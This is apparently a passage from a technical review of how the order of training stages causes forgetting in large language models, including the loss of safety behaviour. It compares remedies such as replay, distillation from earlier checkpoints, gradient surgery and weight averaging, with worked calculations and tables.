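Developers can find forgetting only in the skills they test. Wang and colleagues taught tool calling during SFT but left it out of the tables that compare scores across stages. Their final 8-billion-parameter model, which has two modes, scored 64.4 on a tool-calling test, while Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size scored 68.1. No published score shows whether the five RL stages eroded the skill or SFT never taught it well. These tables also omit safety, although the SFT data included it and preference RL aimed partly at harmlessness.

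Outside researchers can fill gaps in a developer's report when the developer releases the intermediate models, as they did for Olmo 3 with tests of safety and of agreement with users' beliefs. The developer doesn't choose these tests, but the results still cover only the one order in which it trained the model.

Outsiders cannot make even this check for many leading models, because the developers publish neither the stage order nor the intermediate checkpoints. Releasing the weights does not solve the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, combines a reasoning mode and a direct mode and matches an earlier model trained only to reason, but Wang and colleagues note that its developers have not disclosed the technical details.

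## Attempts to remove the effect of order

When a score falls during a later stage, the model may have lost the skill or may only have stopped using it. Retraining on a few examples of the skill can help to tell which. If a few hundred examples restore the score but teach almost nothing to a model that never had the skill, most of the skill must have survived, and the order of training did less lasting damage than the drop suggests. Dong and colleagues ran both tests for mathematics and found that 430 examples from the earlier stage restored far more of the skill than they could teach on their own.

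### Retraining on a little of the old data

Ung and colleagues' models lost up to 47 points on a safety task after capability training. The researchers added a third stage that returned to the safety data. In one set of runs, this stage lasted 100 steps, the same as each earlier stage, and used between 0 and 100 percent of the original safety examples. Five percent, about 112 examples for most tasks, nearly restored the accuracy the model had after its first stage, and larger shares added little. In another set of runs, the model had all the safety data but trained for fewer steps, and most of the improvement came within the first few steps.

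Both versions use somewhat more training or data than the 5 percent suggests. With the reported overall batch of 128 examples, 100 steps on the small sample go through 12,800 examples, so the model saw each of the 112 more than a hundred times. Five steps on the full data go through 640 different examples. Ung and colleagues did not combine a small sample with a short stage. The third stage lowered capability scores slightly, least for ARC and most for CQA2.

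This fast recovery fits the idea that capability training had suppressed the safety behaviour without erasing it. On BBQ, for example, the model had probably stopped choosing "can't answer", and 112 examples could plausibly bring that option back. But a model with no earlier safety stage might have learned just as much from the same examples, and Ung and colleagues did not train one. Their result shows that a small number of examples can reverse the loss, but not whether the original learning survived.

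Replay doesn't remove the order effect either. The repaired model trained on safety, then capability, then safety again, so it ended with safety, which gave the better average when it came last in the same study. Another round of capability training could undo the repair, and Ung and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work. Replay also requires the old data, which people who fine-tune a downloaded model often don't have.

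### Distillation from earlier checkpoints

A developer who has saved the model after each stage can use those checkpoints in place of old answers. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a 744-billion-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes SFT followed by three RL stages: reasoning, agentic tasks such as software repair and web search, and general conversation. To recover skills lost along the way, the developers finished with a stage of on-policy distillation:

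1. The final checkpoints of the preceding stages become the teachers.
2. The developers sample prompts from each teacher's own RL training set and mix them in chosen proportions.
3. The current model, the student, writes an answer to each prompt.
4. The teacher scores each token of the answer with the same difference in log probability that Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses.
5. The developers run the same GRPO update as in the reasoning stage, with this score in place of the usual comparison between answers.

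In the earlier example, where the teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 and the student assigns 0.3, the score starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.18 once training has raised the student's probability to 0.5, and to zero at 0.6. The pull towards the teacher therefore weakens as the student's probability approaches the teacher's.

The average score also has a simple meaning. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4 while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Their scores are 0.69 and −0.56. The student writes the first token 30 percent of the time, so its average score is 0.3 × 0.69 − 0.7 × 0.56 = −0.18. In general,

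$$\sum_y \pi_S(y)\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_S(y)}=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Raising the average score is the same as reducing the student's divergence from the teacher.

On-policy distillation averages its loss over what the student writes, so the teacher never scores an answer that the student no longer produces. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) points out a related weakness. A negative score makes the sampled token less likely but doesn't indicate which token should replace it. Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary would show which, but the teacher would then have to return a probability for every possible token at every position.

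Ordinary GRPO scores each answer by comparing it with others to the same prompt, and the GLM-5 developers sampled 32 answers per prompt for reasoning. Distillation uses a teacher's score, which needs no such comparison, so in the final stage they sampled one answer per prompt and used batches of 1,024. But the teachers, each as large as the student, have to run alongside it.

The GLM-5 developers do not give scores from just before and just after this stage, so their account explains the method but is not evidence that it worked. They say it recovers skills from the reasoning and general RL stages, but do not mention the agentic stage between them.

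### How much distillation recovered

Yang and colleagues published scores for distillation in Nemotron-Cascade 2. Their distillation typically converged in 40 to 50 steps of 512 answers, or at most about 26,000 answers. The two earlier RL stages, which had caused the regressions, used about half a million, so the distillation to repair them took around a twentieth as much sampling.

The mathematics result looks most like a recovery, because the student returned to the score of the SFT checkpoint used as its teacher, and the finished model still scored at that level after four more RL stages. But there was little to recover, since the gap was only about two points on a 30-problem test, or less than one problem per attempt.

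The 30-point gain in creative writing came at least partly from learning a new skill, because the chat teacher had gone through preference RL and the student had not. Distillation can therefore teach a skill about as fast as it restores one. Quick recovery under distillation is weaker evidence that the student had kept the skill than quick recovery from a few old examples, because the teacher guides the student on every token.

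The teacher also has to be better than the student on the prompts it scores. Acikgoz and colleagues improved a student through RL, but it got worse when they distilled it from a teacher hardly better than itself. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by using their strongest checkpoint for each subject as the teacher. Zhang warns more generally that matching a teacher closely on individual tokens can fail to improve success on the whole task.

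The position of the distillation stage matters too. The GLM-5 developers put it last, so no later training can undo it. Yang and colleagues put it third of seven, so nothing repaired any skill that the later RL stages damaged.

### Merging specialists instead of training in sequence

A developer can also avoid the sequence by training a specialist on each subject from the same starting point, then having a single student learn from all the specialists at once. Hua and colleagues did this with their six negotiation specialists, and the distilled model recovered 92.6 percent of the specialists' average advantage in 60 steps.

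If that advantage is the gap between the specialists' average of 0.619 and the untrained model's 0.389, the merged model scored about 0.60. This is between the scores of the random-order cascade (0.584) and the chosen-order cascade (0.627), although the differences are small.

The 60 steps do not include training the specialists, which took up to 200 steps each. Choosing the cascade order also required the specialists, so distillation took less compute to combine them. A developer who picks an order at random needs no specialists.

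Large developers have adopted related methods. Zhang lists DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose technical reports describe on-policy distillation, for purposes that include combining several expert teachers. Cai and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with mixed RL after distillation from experts, but that no detailed analysis is public. These reports do not show that the approach works better than training in sequence.

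Merging removes the question of which subject comes first, but the developer then has to decide which teacher scores which prompts and in what proportions to mix them. If two teachers would answer similar prompts differently, the student still has to learn a compromise between them.

### Removing conflicts from joint training

Joint training has no order either, but subjects can interfere within a single update. When Cai and colleagues compared the gradients of chat and mathematics during mixed RL, the two frequently pointed in conflicting directions. Gradient surgery, a method from 2020, removes the conflicting part before each update. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the directions in which the weights would move to improve each subject fastest. The directions conflict if $g_1\cdot g_2<0$, and the algorithm then replaces them with

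$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2,\qquad g_2'=g_2-\frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1$$

and updates the model with $g_1'+g_2'$.

Suppose $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. The squared length of $g_2$ is 2, so surgery gives $g_1'=(1,0)+\tfrac12(-1,1)=(0.5,0.5)$ and, by the same calculation, $g_2'=(0,1)$. Plain mixing would add the original vectors and move the weights by (0, 1), which does not improve the first subject because (0, 1) is perpendicular to $g_1$. After surgery the update is (0.5, 1.5). Its dot product with $g_1$ is 0.5, so the first subject now improves, and its dot product with $g_2$ is still 1.

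Cai and colleagues apply this calculation separately to each module of the network, such as the attention block in one layer. Suppose the model in the example has a second module with a single weight, where the two subjects' gradients are 1 and 3. The product over the whole model is −1 + 3 = 2, so global surgery would find no conflict and leave the first module's gradients unchanged, whereas modular surgery would correct them. Conversely, a conflict in one module can make global surgery alter modules in which the subjects' gradients agree.

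The table shows average scores over eleven tests of mathematics, chat, instruction following and general ability. All the runs trained on mixed data.

| Model and subjects | Plain mixing | Global surgery | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama, mathematics and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, with instruction following | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
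| Llama, with instruction following | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

With two subjects, modular surgery scored 4.5 points higher than plain mixing on Qwen and 4.3 points higher on Llama. Nearly all of this gain came from surgery itself rather than from the modular design, since the modular version beat the global one by only 0.7 points on Qwen and 0.1 on Llama. Modular surgery also beat the better of the two sequential orders, which averaged 42.0 on Qwen and 27.9 on Llama.

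About 3 of the 4.5 points gained on Qwen come from AlpacaEval, which rose from 26.2 to 59.3. AlpacaEval also moved most when Cai and colleagues swapped the order of chat and mathematics, so it may be unstable. With a third subject, the gain on Qwen shrank to 0.4 points, well within what chance could produce. Llama gained 5.3 points in that setting, so the method looks useful on Llama but doubtful on Qwen.

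The calculation takes only about 163 seconds in a 30-hour training run. The main difficulty is memory, because the algorithm keeps a gradient and a corrected copy of it for every subject. Two subjects need four vectors, each as long as the model's list of weights, and the 21 environments of Nemotron 3 Super would need 42. Spreading the vectors over many processors makes this manageable. With three or more subjects, the result can also depend on which conflict the algorithm removes first, so it shuffles the subjects for every update.

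Surgery needs data for all the subjects at once. It can help a developer who is choosing between a mixture and a sequence, but not someone who receives a finished model and wants to add one more skill.

### Averaging weights

Averaging the weights of two models takes the least compute of any way to combine them. The curvature formula from the continual-learning experiments shows why this could work. In the earlier example with two weights, training on task A and then moving to the minimum for task B raised A's loss by 0.458, and the reverse order raised B's loss by 0.125. Loss near a minimum grows with the square of the distance, so a model halfway between the two minima has a quarter of each rise, 0.115 on A and 0.031 on B. The total, 0.146, is lower than the rise from A-then-B and slightly higher than the rise from B-then-A. The halfway model is the same whichever task comes first, provided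 that both models started from the same point and trained separately.

The calculation assumes that the loss stays bowl-shaped between the two models, which isn't always true of language models. Cai and colleagues used simple averaging as a baseline on Qwen. The averaged model scored 59.6 in mathematics, slightly above plain mixing at 58.9, but only 6.9 in chat, against 38.0. Part of that gap is suspect, because the averaged model scored −24.8 in creative writing, on a test that Cai and colleagues describe as running from 0 to 100. Its other two chat scores were also well below those of plain mixing, at 33.0 against 47.1 and 12.4 against 26.2.

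Averaging seems to work better when the models are close together. Kim and colleagues got safer answers by averaging models from a single fine-tuning run, and researchers who merged a financial model with its starting model protected its skills outside finance. Neither experiment tried to combine two specialized models.

### Whether the repairs restore safety

Most of these methods were developed to protect benchmark scores, and only some of the experiments measured safety.

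| Remedy | What the developer must have | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Some of the old examples | Bias and toxicity tasks recovered almost fully |
| Distillation from checkpoints | Saved models, and prompts that call for the old skill | No safety test in the main results for Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
| Gradient surgery | Data for every subject at once | None in the experiments by Cai and colleagues |
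| Weight averaging | Models with a common starting point | Fewer unsafe answers along one run, by keyword matching |

The gap matters most for distillation, because a teacher can restore only behavior that the prompts elicit. The SFT data for Nemotron-Cascade 2 included about 4,000 safety examples, but none of its three teachers was dedicated to refusing dangerous requests. If the RL stages weakened refusals, distillation on prompts about other subjects would have been unlikely to restore them, and the benchmark scores would not have shown the loss.

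Adding a safety teacher would be simple in principle. The smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model, for instance, gave fewer unsafe answers after SFT than after its final RL stage, so the SFT checkpoint would be a natural teacher for harmful requests. People who fine-tune a downloaded model lack the developer's safety data and intermediate checkpoints, but they could use the original model as the teacher on a set of harmful prompts. This would test whether the original refusals can be restored without the original data, though only if the fine-tuned model still refuses often enough for the teacher to reinforce those refusals.
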